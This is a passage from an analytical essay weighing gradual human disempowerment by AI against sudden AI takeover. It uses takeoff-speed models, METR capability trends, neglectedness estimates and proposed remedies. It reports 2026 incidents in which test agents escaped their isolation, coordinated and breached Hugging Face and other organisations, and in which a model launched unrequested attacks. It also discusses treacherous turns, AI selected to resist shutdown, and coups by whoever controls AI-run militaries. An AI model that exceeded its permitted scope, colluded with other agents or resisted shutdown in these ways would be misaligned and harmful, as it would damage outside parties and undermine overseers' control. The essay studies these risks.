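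The case for waiting relies on gradual disempowerment becoming legible as it unfolds. Dai is less hopeful that leaders will understand such problems. In *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, he lists many that they may not grasp, including dangers from the economy after AGI such as a growing concentration of resources and power. He feels some hopelessness about explaining them all, and suggests that future AI advisers might understand them instead. But many of the problems are philosophical, so the advisers would have to be good at philosophy, which he thinks most people have not yet recognised as a problem either.

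Another reader thought that gradual disempowerment is legible to some groups and illegible to others, since Mowshowitz finds it obvious and Greenblatt doesn't think it would be a problem if people solved alignment. But calling the problem illegible assumes that it is real, and Greenblatt could fairly reply that he understands the argument and disagrees with it.

Commenters on Dai's post also doubted that leaders stop even for problems they understand. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after its chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". A single contract proves little about how leaders would treat a threat to their own power. But if the commenter is right, that weakens the case for waiting as much as Dai's argument, because Davidson also expects people to act once the harm becomes visible.

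Dai considered Christiano's counterargument that researchers may need to solve legible problems, such as aligning current models, before they can solve less legible ones. Another commenter worried less about lost time and more that progress on legible problems often makes the illegible ones worse. The commenter's main example was training AI on human approval, which makes assistants more helpful but can also make them flatter their users, as OpenAI found.

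One commenter asked Dai which problems people couldn't put off until they had built a corrigible AGI, one that would accept correction. Dai answered that morality is unsolved. The commenter thought this problem was more tractable than Dai did, but agreed that corrigibility has a serious drawback, because someone has to decide when and how to correct the AGI. That decision can't wait for the AGI's advice, since whoever controls the system when it first works will already have the power to correct it.

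## How takeoff speed decides which danger comes first

Takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, can divide people who agree about most other things. Gradual disempowerment requires a period in which AI outcompetes people at most kinds of work but no AI system, and nobody using one, can take over. Somebody might gain control of the first AGI one year after AI starts replacing people across society, or twenty years after. If progress is fast enough, the period may be too short for institutions to change much.

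Some sceptics expect the takeoff to be short. In Greenblatt's model of a race between two AI companies, neither is ever more than three months ahead. Even Mowshowitz, who largely agrees with the proponents, likens gradual disempowerment to a "slow takeoff" and says it is gradual only by comparison with the standard takeover story.

Duvenaud conceded to Greenblatt that evidence that things were likely to move faster "would be a good objection to the plausibility of this scenario". He described *Gradual Disempowerment* as largely an argument about the effects of sustained technological unemployment without breakthroughs in alignment and cooperation. He still thought that a misaligned civilisation might be a second alignment problem, which people would have to solve in addition to aligning the AI systems themselves.

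### Two windows, 18 months and 20 years

The window for gradual disempowerment starts when AI can do most of the work of the economy, culture and the state better and more cheaply than people. It ends when an AI system, or a small group using one, could seize control and keep it. If a takeover becomes possible before AI can do most of that work, there is no window.

Suppose again that people lose a tenth of their remaining influence each year. After *W* years they have

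influence left = 0.9^W

The table compares a window of 18 months with one of 20 years. The rates are invented.

| | 18 months | 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Influence people have left | 85% | 12% |
| Size of an economy that grows 30% a year, compared with the start | 1.5 times | 190 times |
| National elections, if a country holds one every four years | none or one | five |

In the 18-month case, a ministry replaces many of its clerks with AI, but when the 18 months end, the clerks are still looking for work and could return to their old jobs. The baker has handed ordering and pricing to her agent but still remembers how to do both. People have lost income and some bargaining power, but what happens to them next depends mostly on whether the most powerful AI is aligned and who controls it.

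After 20 years, a clerk who was 45 at the start has reached retirement age, and the ministry may employ nobody who has ever decided a case without AI. Adults in their twenties grew up without expecting to work. Political parties have had five elections to learn that votes matter less than the support of AI companies. Duvenaud adds that the slower things change, the harder it is to tell a selfish power grab from an effort to grow to avoid being outcompeted. He asks whether starting a company or a political party would count as a power grab.

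The economic outcomes he fears most would also take a long time or very fast growth. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said the early years would probably look good for the average person, as goods and services became much cheaper. He expects the frightening phase to come later, once the machine economy has doubled so many times that people have to compete with machines for scarce land or energy. They might lose the competition for political power well before that.

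The end of the window is only the point at which a takeover becomes possible. Suppose gradual disempowerment takes 20 years to become irreversible, and that once a takeover is possible it has a fixed chance *h* of happening each year. If the window lasts *W* years, the chance that gradual disempowerment finishes first is

(1 − h)^(20 − W)

| Yearly chance of takeover once it is possible | 18-month window | 10-year window | 20-year window |
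|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83% | 90% | 100% |
| 10% | 14% | 35% | 100% |
| 30% | 0.1% | 3% | 100% |

Takeoff speed decides which danger comes first if a takeover is likely as soon as it becomes possible. If alignment has gone well and governments have guarded against coups, the yearly chance of a takeover might be nearer 1%, and speed would make little difference. So the objection from speed is strongest for people who expect misaligned AI. Someone who expects developers to solve alignment needs another reason to dismiss gradual disempowerment, such as Greenblatt's argument that honest AI would warn people in time.

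### A slow loss that ends in a fast one

Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that in the most likely future, people go some way towards gradual disempowerment and then fail at alignment or lose control in a much faster takeover. He imagines this happening after AI has replaced much of the military, or after people have lost touch with the institutions of the state.

He gave an example of what people would lose. If a man declares himself president on the radio today, anyone who knows a few soldiers can call them to find out whether it is true, and the man would also have to persuade commanders to accept him. If a few people hold the administrator passwords to a robot army, nobody outside that group can check who is in charge, and whoever gets the passwords doesn't have to persuade anybody.

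On this account, handing work to AI helps to close the window, because a takeover is easier once machines do the jobs of soldiers and officials. Raymond Douglas told Roger that this was a good part of his interest in the subject. He thinks gradual disempowerment raises the risk of takeover much as races between developers do, only more generally, and he admitted that the paper doesn't develop the connection. The paper makes a stronger claim, that people could lose everything without any takeover. Douglas's claim is easier to defend because it holds even if the window is fairly short.

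A slow takeoff wouldn't remove the need for alignment research either. *Nice-ish Smooth Takeoff Probably Kills Us in a Few Decades* addresses people who expect slow progress and hope that defensive technology will keep up with new threats. It argues, without much confidence, that unless they solve some hard alignment problems early in the takeoff, most people alive today will probably live to see a result they find sad. One difficulty it names is getting fast-moving agents to leave people's property alone when people seem to move as slowly as plants.

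### Whether smooth progress has to be slow

Kulveit has long thought of AI progress as mostly continuous. About three years before the paper, he replied in a comment to Eliezer Yudkowsky, known for warning that AI could kill everyone. Kulveit objected to drawing a sharp line between AI too weak to help with alignment and AI that could help but would kill people. He thought that apparent jumps often turn out to be smooth when examined closely, and that developers with good oversight could slow down in time.

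A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* used this to explain why Kulveit and Greenblatt disagree, but stressed that he was giving only his understanding of Kulveit's view. On that understanding, if alignment also improves gradually, there will be no day when people can declare an AI aligned and hand it all the work. They would have to stay involved for many decades, if not indefinitely. During that time they might build powerful AI that passes every test they know of but has faults that appear only over longer periods.

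Another commenter also leaned towards expecting continuous progress but replied that it can still be very fast. Alignment might improve smoothly yet become good enough within months or a few years for people to rely on AI almost indefinitely. Continuous growth can be fast. Over four years, a smoothly growing quantity increases fourfold if it doubles every two years and about 4,000-fold if it doubles every four months.

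Smooth progress can also have sudden effects. Suppose an AI's error rate in checking invoices falls steadily from 4% to 1% while human clerks stay at 2%. Once the AI's rate drops below 2%, every firm that compares the two will gain a reason to switch at about the same time. So continuous progress alone doesn't support Kulveit's timeline of decades. A better argument for it is that some faults take years to appear, and developers can't find those sooner by running more machines.

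Duvenaud worries that AI will improve without a sudden jump. He told 80,000 Hours that if everybody got much more capable AI on the same day and asked it what to do for the good of humanity, things would probably go very well. He expects more powerful AI to reach people gradually, roughly in order of how much power they already have, while competition keeps them focused on their own interests. But a jump inside one company would not help people coordinate, and would probably end their chance to do so.

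### Whether a short window brings a hasty handoff

The proponents' best answer to the objection from speed is that faster progress also makes people hand over decisions to AI faster. Krueger doubts that anyone will have enough incentive to use AI for the common good, especially if they have only a few years. He expects reckless and short-sighted decisions about building and using AI, like those he sees in the current AI race.

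Suppose a firm spends a month checking each new model before trusting it, so that its AI is always a month behind its rivals'. If the useful output of AI doubles every two years, the rivals' AI produces about 3% more. If it doubles every four months, the rivals' AI produces 19% more, and if it doubles every month, twice as much. The same month of checking puts a firm much further behind when progress is fast, so more firms will skip it.

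This undermines the assumption that people lose a fixed share of their influence each year. Suppose instead that with each new generation of AI, institutions hand over 19% of the decisions people still make. After ten generations, people make 12% of the decisions they started with, whether those generations arrive over 20 years or over 18 months.

Institutions probably couldn't keep up with an eight-week cycle, because contracts run for years, unions negotiate, and laws and machinery take time to change. The actual loss in a short window would therefore fall between the yearly model's 15% and the generational model's 88%. A hasty handoff would also be easier to undo in one respect, because the people who used to make the decisions would still be around.

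Duvenaud's example of haste is the AI companies. Some of their leaders believed that AI could be an existential danger and concluded that they had to start their own laboratory to have any influence. He says OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are separate companies because the people involved failed to get along on this question. The example shows that people can hurry towards a danger they understand, but it concerns building AI and is only weak evidence of how firms or ministries will use it.

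The result of a hasty handoff depends on how well aligned the AI is. Davidson accepts that competition could push people into handing decisions to misaligned AI, and if they do so within 18 months, a takeover is likely. The proponents are therefore right that a short window wouldn't make people safe, but the harm would look more like the danger that Greenblatt and Davidson already put first.

Duvenaud also describes a race whose outcome may not depend on takeoff speed. People now have a lot of influence over their institutions but coordinate badly. He expects their influence to shrink while AI makes coordination easier, and asks whether they will still have enough influence to shape the resulting agreements. If AI speeds up both changes equally, they will still happen in the same order.

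### How fast AI is improving in late 2026

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates the longest tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, judged by how long they take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts this at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 (released March 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) lists at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

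METR's January figures implied that the length of task AI models can complete had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), using the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project estimated 4 to 4.5 months in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026).

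Going from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes seven doublings, which is about 28 months at four months per doubling, or about four years at the older rate of seven months. Either would be fast by government standards, but the extrapolation goes far beyond what METR can measure. METR's tasks are also mostly in software, and an AI that fails half the time is a poor replacement for an employee.

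METR's trend is one of repeated doubling, which is both continuous and fast, so it supports Kulveit's view that progress is smooth and his critics' view that it is fast. But neither the trend nor a reliable date for AGI would show how long the window will be. AGI could arrive in 2050 and become far more capable than people within months, or arrive in 2030 and improve slowly for decades.

Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that he saw a 70% to 80% chance that the world will have lost almost everything he values by 2100. Wiblin had asked how much of the risk came from a sudden loss of control and how much from a gradual one, but Duvenaud gave only the total.

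### How quickly firms might replace people

Firms may change more slowly than the models do, since using AI for some tasks is far from replacing the people who did them. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin accepted that mass unemployment could take quite a while, because machines may have to be well above human level before people can't get jobs at all, but he saw this as a delay. He expected that once firms had rebuilt their factories and offices around AI, involving a person would slow the work down and introduce errors.

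Duvenaud explained that people might then lose their jobs because employing them is a nuisance and costs money beyond their wages, even though in principle there is always some wage at which a person is worth hiring. He pointed out that firms don't want to hire 12-year-olds even for a dollar an hour. If competition from AI cut the value of a clerk's work to $5 an hour and supervising her cost $6, her employer would lose money even if she worked for nothing.

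### What the gap between capability and adoption means

If AI companies' systems become powerful enough to seize control while most firms are still experimenting with chatbots, takeover becomes possible before people have lost much influence, as the sceptics expect. If METR's recent trend continues, within about two and a half years a model might succeed half the time at software tasks that would take a person a year. That may be too soon for most firms to have reorganised around AI.

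But adoption would also look slow during a long window. If no takeover follows, institutions will spend many years replacing people one department at a time, the process Kulveit and colleagues describe. A slowdown at the AI companies, several of which paused some work in 2026, could lengthen the window by delaying the most dangerous systems while institutions kept adopting existing ones.

The gap could also close suddenly. Firms that have held back because AI is unreliable might all adopt it once it is reliable enough for their needs, as in the invoice clerk example. By then the available AI might be far better than the systems they had tested, and they would have little experience supervising it. That would be the hasty handoff Krueger fears, after years of little apparent change.

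The sceptics' case would be stronger if the length of the tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, took less and less time to double, because that would suggest that AI-led research was speeding up further AI research. It would also be stronger if one developer pulled more than a few months ahead of the others, or if the best models inside the companies became much more capable than the ones customers could buy. Evidence that AI systems were deceiving their developers would strengthen it too, because deception would make a takeover more likely as soon as one became possible.

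The proponents' case would be stronger if the doubling time held steady and several developers stayed close together while adoption accelerated. Job losses would have to reach experienced workers, and labour's share of US income would have to fall for several years. It would help to know whether firms that drop human review grow faster than those that keep it, and whether the difference lasts. The evidence would be stronger still if a government raised more of its revenue from AI companies and became less responsive to voters.

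Rising living standards would be little evidence for either side, because both expect them at first. Duvenaud compares people reassured by such gains to a turkey that takes each day's feeding as evidence that the farmer means it well.

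## The objection that extra effort does more against takeover

Someone can accept that gradual disempowerment is possible, and that there may be time for it to happen, and still advise the next researcher to work on takeover. The value of adding one researcher to a problem is

value = p × s × r

where *p* is the probability of the harm, *s* is how bad it would be, and *r* is the share of the risk that the researcher removes. If a harm has a 20% chance of happening and one more researcher cuts that risk by one part in 10,000, she lowers the chance to 19.998%. If the harm would kill everyone, that tiny change is still worth 160,000 lives on average.

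Two of the sceptics applied this reasoning to their own time. Davidson said he wouldn't spend longer on the subject than the couple of days he had spent on his notes. Greenblatt ended his exchange with Krueger by saying he shouldn't engage further for now unless somebody wanted to "trade favors" for it.

### What the probabilities cover

Davidson's guess of a tenfold gap in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* covers only total disempowerment in a world where alignment is solved. It leaves out the case of intermediate misalignment, for which he gave no number. It also compares total disempowerment with every catastrophe that misalignment could cause, a wider category than takeover. So even on his view, the gap between gradual disempowerment as a whole and takeover is probably less than tenfold.

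The commenter who answered Roger gave a combined 40% chance to gradual disempowerment, extreme power concentration and the loss of democracy. He gave 20% to AI that schemes and 10% to a direct takeover after safety measures. It is unclear whether he meant 10% as the overall chance of takeover or as the chance if AI schemes. In the second case, the overall chance would be 2%.

These are all personal judgements, not derived from data. Much of the disagreement between Davidson's one to ten and the commenter's ratio of four to one is about how to group the risks. The commenter put power concentration on the same side as gradual disempowerment, while Davidson put it on the other. If misalignment catastrophe has a 20% chance, Davidson's ratio gives power concentration 20% and total disempowerment 2%. Moving power concentration to the commenter's side makes the comparison 22% against 20%.

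The harms also differ in severity. The outcomes in the commenter's 40% would have to be, on average, a quarter as bad as takeover to matter as much as a 10% chance of it. A country that stopped holding real elections but kept its people comfortable might be less than a quarter as bad, but a permanent loss of human control everywhere would probably be at least that bad.

Wiblin asked Duvenaud whether the case for concern was stronger for someone who cares about people alive today or about the long-run future. Duvenaud thought the two concerns went together, because it would be strange to kill or disempower existing people and still end up with a future they would endorse. But in Davidson's scenario, people live on while the universe's resources go to waste. Someone who cares only about people alive today would count that as a modest harm, while someone who cares about the whole future might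 consider it almost as bad as a takeover.

### The people already at work

Neglectedness affects *r*, because the first few people on a problem usually accomplish more than those who join a crowd. One simple assumption is that each doubling of the workforce removes the same amount of risk. Then

r = k / N

where *N* is the number of people already at work and *k* measures how easy the problem is to make progress on. The hundredth person does a tenth as much as the tenth.

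*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field has about 1,100 full-time-equivalent workers, with 600 in technical research and 500 in other work such as policy and advocacy. The same author's 2022 count was 400, including 300 in technical research. If an additional technical researcher's contribution is inversely proportional to the number of technical researchers, one more now contributes about half as much as in 2022.

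These totals don't show how many people work on each danger. Technical research includes much besides preventing takeover, and some policy work would help against both. Suppose, for the sake of the calculation, that 1,000 people work on takeover and 100 on gradual disempowerment. With probabilities of 20% and 2%, and everything else equal, an extra person is worth

takeover: 0.20 × k / 1,000 = 0.0002k

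gradual disempowerment: 0.02 × k / 100 = 0.0002k

If one risk is ten times less likely than another but has a tenth as many people working on it, one more person does equal good working on either. The table shows how many people would have to work on gradual disempowerment before one more person would do more good working on takeover, if 1,000 people already work on takeover.

| Probability times severity, compared with takeover | If progress is equally easy | If progress is a fifth as easy |
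|---|---|---|
| A tenth (Davidson's ratio) | 100 | 20 |
| Equal | 1,000 | 200 |
| Four times (the commenter's 40% against 10%) | 4,000 | 800 |

According to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, 489 non-technical workers work at 45 organisations, or about 11 each, so 100 people would be roughly nine organisations of average size. Kulveit guessed that fewer than ten economists take gradual disempowerment seriously. This suggests that fewer than 100 people work on it, but his guess covers only one profession, and taking a problem seriously isn't the same as working on it.

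The available funding figure is even less reliable. A commenter who questioned Duvenaud about priorities put AI safety spending at $0.1 billion a year, without giving a source. That is about $91,000 for each of 1,100 people, which would have to cover computing and offices as well as pay, so the true total is probably higher. The commenter also didn't divide the figure between takeover and gradual disempowerment.

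The calculation also supports Krueger's complaint that Davidson's test set too high a bar, a complaint that led Davidson to qualify his post. Under the assumptions above, the best division of 1,100 people between risks of 20% and 2% puts 100 of them on the smaller risk, so Davidson's tenfold ratio still supports having a small number of people work on the problem.

### How much one more person could do

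The sceptics' objection is strongest on *k*. Duvenaud himself called gradual disempowerment "much less shovel-ready" than research on the "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates until it is strong enough to betray people. He also thought treacherous turn research was still underfunded in absolute terms.

Duvenaud told Wiblin that how to align a civilisation was even more underinvested relative to its importance, but "way harder to make progress on". He added that it is less neglected in one sense, because nobody opposes better institutions. The number of people working on it would be enormous if it included everyone who tries to improve government or forecasting. Duvenaud thinks the neglected part is designing institutions with the help of language models, and for a future in which people could lose everything because of bad institutions.

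The commenter who questioned Duvenaud also doubted that early work could succeed. He imagined a tiny group in 1990 that foresaw the fake news and democratic backsliding of around 2020. He asked whether this group, with $100 million a year and a mediocre reputation, could have used its head start to fix problems that people in 2020 couldn't. He was unsure of his own argument, and Duvenaud's reply didn't address the analogy.

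The analogy gives good reason to doubt that a small group can persuade a whole society in advance. Takeover research depends less on persuasion, since an engineer can test whether a monitoring system catches a deceptive model before most voters have heard of the problem. But the group in 1990 could have done something easier, such as tracking trust in news every year, which would have given people in 2020 thirty years of data.

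Researchers studying gradual disempowerment have begun to look for questions they can test. Wiblin suggested that critics might call this work the most difficult kind of social science, because researchers can't confidently explain why today's governments have the form they do. Duvenaud had already thought the same. He and several colleagues are training language models only on text written before a cutoff date such as 1930. They plan to ask such a model for likely newspaper headlines from 1940, check how much probability it assigns to the real ones, and improve their method before using it to forecast the 2030s. A machine-learning researcher could work on this today, though a method that predicts the 1940s well might fail in an economy that no longer needs human workers.

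Where an additional person can do more also depends on their skills. Duvenaud thought the two problems might need somewhat different skills, which would make the choice between them less important. He told Wiblin he was a computer scientist doing an "amateur job" and hoped historians, sociologists and economists would feel provoked into doing better.

Suppose that 50 people work on gradual disempowerment and that Davidson's ratio is right. An engineer who is five times better at takeover research should work on takeover, because 50 is above her threshold of 20 in the table. A historian who is five times better at studying institutions should work on gradual disempowerment, because her threshold is 500. The sceptics mostly write for technical alignment researchers, and their advice may well be right for that audience, but it applies much less to a historian.

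AI may also change where an extra engineer is most useful. The 2026 experiments suggest that agents could do more of the work of fixing failures that already have benchmarks. If they do, an extra engineer will add less to that work and more to problems without benchmarks. Many of those problems also concern takeover, such as judging whether a highly capable model is hiding its intentions, so this doesn't necessarily favour work on gradual disempowerment.

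### Protecting specific safeguards

Roger suggested that the next person could also spend their time directly defending his three background conditions: honest AI, no strong rights for AI that people don't yet trust, and no global war. He considered these only fairly likely to hold, and argued that losing them would be catastrophic in many more scenarios than those in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

Work on AI honesty shows why this is attractive. An AI that lies to its owners could help cause a takeover, a coup or a slow loss of control, so preventing lying reduces all of these risks. Roger's rough estimates imply about a 28% chance that honesty fails as a safeguard, compared with the 2% chance of total disempowerment in the example above. If every failure were a catastrophe, cutting the risk of failure by a given percentage would do 14 times as much good as cutting the risk of disempowerment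 by the same percentage.

Roger also had a specific project in mind, an AI "police" that would keep serious lying by other AI systems rare. He expected that it would be fairly easy to build and that enough people would want it. The commenter who gave the 40% estimate replied that it might struggle to keep up, or lose its funding if it slowed innovation. That worry is reasonable, but it also applies to any institution the proponents might design.

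Only the first of Roger's safeguards is alignment research. Deciding when AI may own property is a job for lawyers and legislators, and preventing war is a job for diplomats. If the safeguard on rights fails in practice without any change in the law, as Douglas expected, following Roger's advice on it would mean studying how people lose control of what they legally own, a central question in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

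### Missing plans for life after AGI

Duvenaud's evidence of neglect comes partly from two years of asking many people at the major AI companies, including founders, for details of a good future after AGI. Almost none had thought about it as much as Greenblatt had, and Duvenaud heard no plan that went much beyond solving alignment while avoiding an arms race. The closest was a checklist by the safety researcher Sam Bowman, which Duvenaud thought barely covered power, the state and what people would do after AGI.

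Duvenaud helped to organise a workshop on the subject in July 2025. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, he said he hoped the workshop would make more people realise that there was "still basically no plan or positive vision out there", but worried it might have the opposite effect.

Greenblatt agreed that the labs don't really have plans. But he said that thinking carefully about the future is hard to do and hard to check, and that it isn't clearly very useful when so much is uncertain. Both sides agree that the subject is neglected, but they disagree about whether more work on it would help.

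Duvenaud's conversations are good evidence that few people at the companies were working on the question in early 2025, but they don't show that more people would have made progress. The companies have to make some of these decisions anyway. In its 2026 constitution, for example, Anthropic had to specify whose instructions Claude should follow and when it should refuse to help a group gain power. Even rough thinking about the long-term effects might improve such documents, and it would take much less work than a full theory of society after AGI.

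### The agent incidents of 2026

In 2025, the sceptics argued mostly from forecasts. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

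The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible (OpenAI, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, August 2026). At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026).

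The UK's AI Security Institute later tested an unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, with the company's cybersecurity filters switched off. The model carried out unrequested attacks on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026).

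The Hugging Face attack showed that large groups of agents can coordinate against their developer's intentions and harm an outside organisation before anyone stops them. This makes takeover more plausible than it looked in 2025. It also weakens the commenter's 10% estimate. That estimate assumed that safety measures would greatly reduce the danger from scheming AI, but one such measure, isolating the agents, failed.

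The incident is weaker evidence that AI systems will seek lasting power. METR judged that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test scored them. They were also taking a test of hacking ability, where attacking computer systems was part of the task. An agent that breaks rules to score well is badly misaligned, but it may have no interest in controlling a country.

The incidents affect the choice between the two problems by changing both the probability of takeover and the number of people at work. Suppose someone who put the chance of takeover at 20% decides that such incidents are twice as likely in a world heading for takeover as in one that isn't. Her estimate rises to 33%. If she keeps the chance of total disempowerment at 2%, the threshold in the table falls from 100 people to 60, so the sceptics' advice applies to more people.

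But an attack on a real company also attracts attention and money. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks that summer, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). If the incidents eventually raise the number of people working on takeover from 1,000 to about 1,700, the threshold returns to 100.

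## Measures that would reduce both risks

Researchers would have less need to choose between takeover and gradual disempowerment if the same measures worked against both. But in his exchange with Krueger, Greenblatt thought the remedies in *Gradual Disempowerment* "mostly wouldn't help" against the dangers he found at least somewhat plausible if people coordinate badly: misaligned AI seeking power, power grabs by humans, widespread use of biological weapons, and industry so large that it boils the oceans.

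### The paper's four remedies

Kulveit and colleagues would begin by measuring human influence. In the economy, they would record AI's share of GDP separately from wages and profits, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much AI spends without supervision. In culture, they would track how much widely consumed content people still create. In politics, they would track the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether citizens can follow it.

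These figures need a baseline, and David Manheim argued in a comment on GideonF's post that nobody has defined one. Most voters in a democracy already can't reliably make a company switch off a particular data centre, because the law protects the company. Another participant replied that a supermajority that cared enough could probably get a law passed. AI's share of the work could also be a misleading measure, because someone who gets a research report by typing one sentence can do more than before, even though AI did nearly all the work. Kulveit and colleagues leave open how to distinguish AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence. Testing whether people can still overrule a system and carry on without it might be more informative.

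Some of these figures would help against takeover and coups, though measurement alone wouldn't prevent either. A rise in spending by unsupervised AI systems might be an early sign that one of them was gathering resources. A count of the military jobs that still need a willing person would show how exposed a country was to a coup.

"Gradual Disempowerment" also proposes limiting AI's influence. Governments would require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict what AI may own, and tax its revenue, partly to pay for keeping people in important sectors. Kulveit and colleagues expect these limits to serve mostly as stopgaps. They admit that the more value a limit sacrifices, the more reason companies have to get around it. Countries that refused the limits might also grow faster, so the most powerful economies could be the ones whose people had the least influence.

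Reviewing every AI decision would be expensive. If a firm's AI makes 10,000 decisions a day and each takes five minutes to review, the firm needs about 104 reviewers working eight-hour days. Reviewing 1% takes about one person, but the firm has to choose which 1%. Two reviewers could check both the most dangerous decisions, which helps against takeover, and a random sample of ordinary ones, which helps to detect gradual disempowerment.

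Greenblatt's charge is least convincing about limits on AI in the army and police. If the law requires people to operate weapons, a would-be dictator needs them to obey, a misaligned AI has fewer weapons to seize, and the government still depends on some of its citizens. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed limits on the domestic use of autonomous weapons and safeguards on government use of AI, according to *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, a summary of his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Taxing AI does much less. The revenue would support people who had lost their wages, but the tax wouldn't restrain a misaligned AI, and anyone who seized the state would control the money.

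Kulveit and colleagues also want to strengthen human influence directly, through faster and more representative democratic processes, AI whose work people can understand, forecasting tools, and AI delegates that argue for each person's interests. They warn that more democracy isn't always safer, because a state that follows every shift in opinion is more exposed to a culture that AI has distorted. Of these proposals, only understandable AI clearly helps against takeover, since a reviewer who can follow a system's reasoning has a better chance of catching deception. Delegates could raise the risk of takeover, because one misaligned model could become the trusted representative of a million people.

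Their last remedy is research into "ecosystem alignment", meaning how to preserve human values and agency in a whole society of interacting people and AI systems. They would draw on fields such as systems ecology and institutional economics, and they say nobody yet has a compelling picture of success. Anyone trying to prevent takeover also needs to understand groups of interacting AI systems, since the attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents acting together. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results become less reliable as testers move from one model to many interacting agents.

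| Remedy | Against AI takeover | Against an AI-enabled coup | Against gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring human influence | Some early warning | Shows where orders no longer need human consent | Needed to detect it |
| Human oversight of critical decisions | Helps if reviewers can stop the action | Strong in the army and police | Slows it while rivals also comply |
| Restricting what AI may own | Makes it harder to gather resources openly | Little | Keeps income in human hands |
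| Taxing AI revenue | Almost none | None, and a usurper inherits the revenue | Replaces wages but adds dependence on the state |
| Better democratic processes and AI delegates | Little, and risky if the delegates are misaligned | Some, while officials still obey elected bodies | Some |
| Aligning whole systems | Useful for groups of agents | Unclear | Potentially the most, but nobody knows how |

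Greenblatt is therefore right about taxes and most democratic reforms. He is also right about biological weapons, which the paper's remedies barely touch. Developers address that danger by testing what models can do and training them to refuse dangerous requests. But he is too dismissive of limits on AI in armed forces and of research on groups of agents.

### How one danger feeds the other

Douglas thinks gradual disempowerment raises the risk of takeover, much as races do. This is a more general reason to expect that some measures would reduce both risks. The army is an example of how disempowerment could make takeover more likely.

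Suppose an illegitimate order to occupy the capital succeeds only if ten commanders all obey, and each has a 70% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance of success is 0.7^10, or about 3%. If the government has replaced five of the commanders with AI that obeys whoever holds the passwords, the chance is 17%. With eight replaced, it is 49%. The order could come from a general or from an AI system that has stolen the passwords. Each replacement increases the danger, even though the government made it for ordinary reasons and the AI's goals haven't changed.

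GideonF describes a slower route from competition to takeover. Even if developers build AI that accepts being switched off, every system will also have other goals, and pursuing them will sometimes interfere with a shutdown by accident. Systems that interfere more often will tend to stay in use longer. Over many generations, this selection could produce AI that people can't switch off and that can take over, even if nobody intended it.

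These arguments are not backed by data, but the one about commanders rests on a premise the sceptics share. Davidson worries about coups largely because AI could replace the people who might refuse to take part. If a fifth of a 20% takeover risk depended on replacing those people, preventing their replacement would reduce the risk by up to four percentage points. That is twice the 2% chance of total disempowerment implied by Davidson's ratio.

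Measures against takeover do less to reduce gradual disempowerment than the reverse. A better method for catching deceptive AI reduces takeover risk, and it may also catch an assistant that secretly serves its developer. But firms that trust their AI more will let it make more decisions, so reducing takeover risk could speed up gradual disempowerment. Davidson wouldn't object to this if the trust were justified.

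### Truthful AI and AI delegates

Truthful AI would help against all three dangers. It could not hide its own plans, an investigator could ask it who had given it secret instructions, and it would warn people who were losing influence. However, Davidson worries that companies might choose not to sell it.

AI companies have so far promised little about honesty. At the White House in late September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord. According to NPR, they pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions and values. A company could keep that promise while selling an assistant that is accurate only where users can check. A stronger rule would require companies to test honesty on questions that users can't check and to publish the results.

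Amodei again comes closest to proposing a legal right, in this case to AI that represents each person. He would let citizens use AI to deal with state decisions about them. A person who has lost a benefit could have her own AI examine the decision, even if a government system had made it. This would help her against a negligent or biased state and might expose abuses early, but it would do little against a ruler who ignores the courts.

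In the forum discussion of Mowshowitz's review, one of the paper's authors said that even fully aligned personal representatives wouldn't necessarily solve collective action problems in people's favour, though he wasn't certain. He gave the example of neighbouring governments in an arms race, each with its own AI diplomat. The diplomats might end the race or start competing to make the first irrevocable threat. He thought the answer depended mainly on whether such problems become easier or harder when everyone gets smarter together. Researchers could begin testing this by having AI negotiators of increasing ability bargain in simulated disputes.

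### Slowing the frontier

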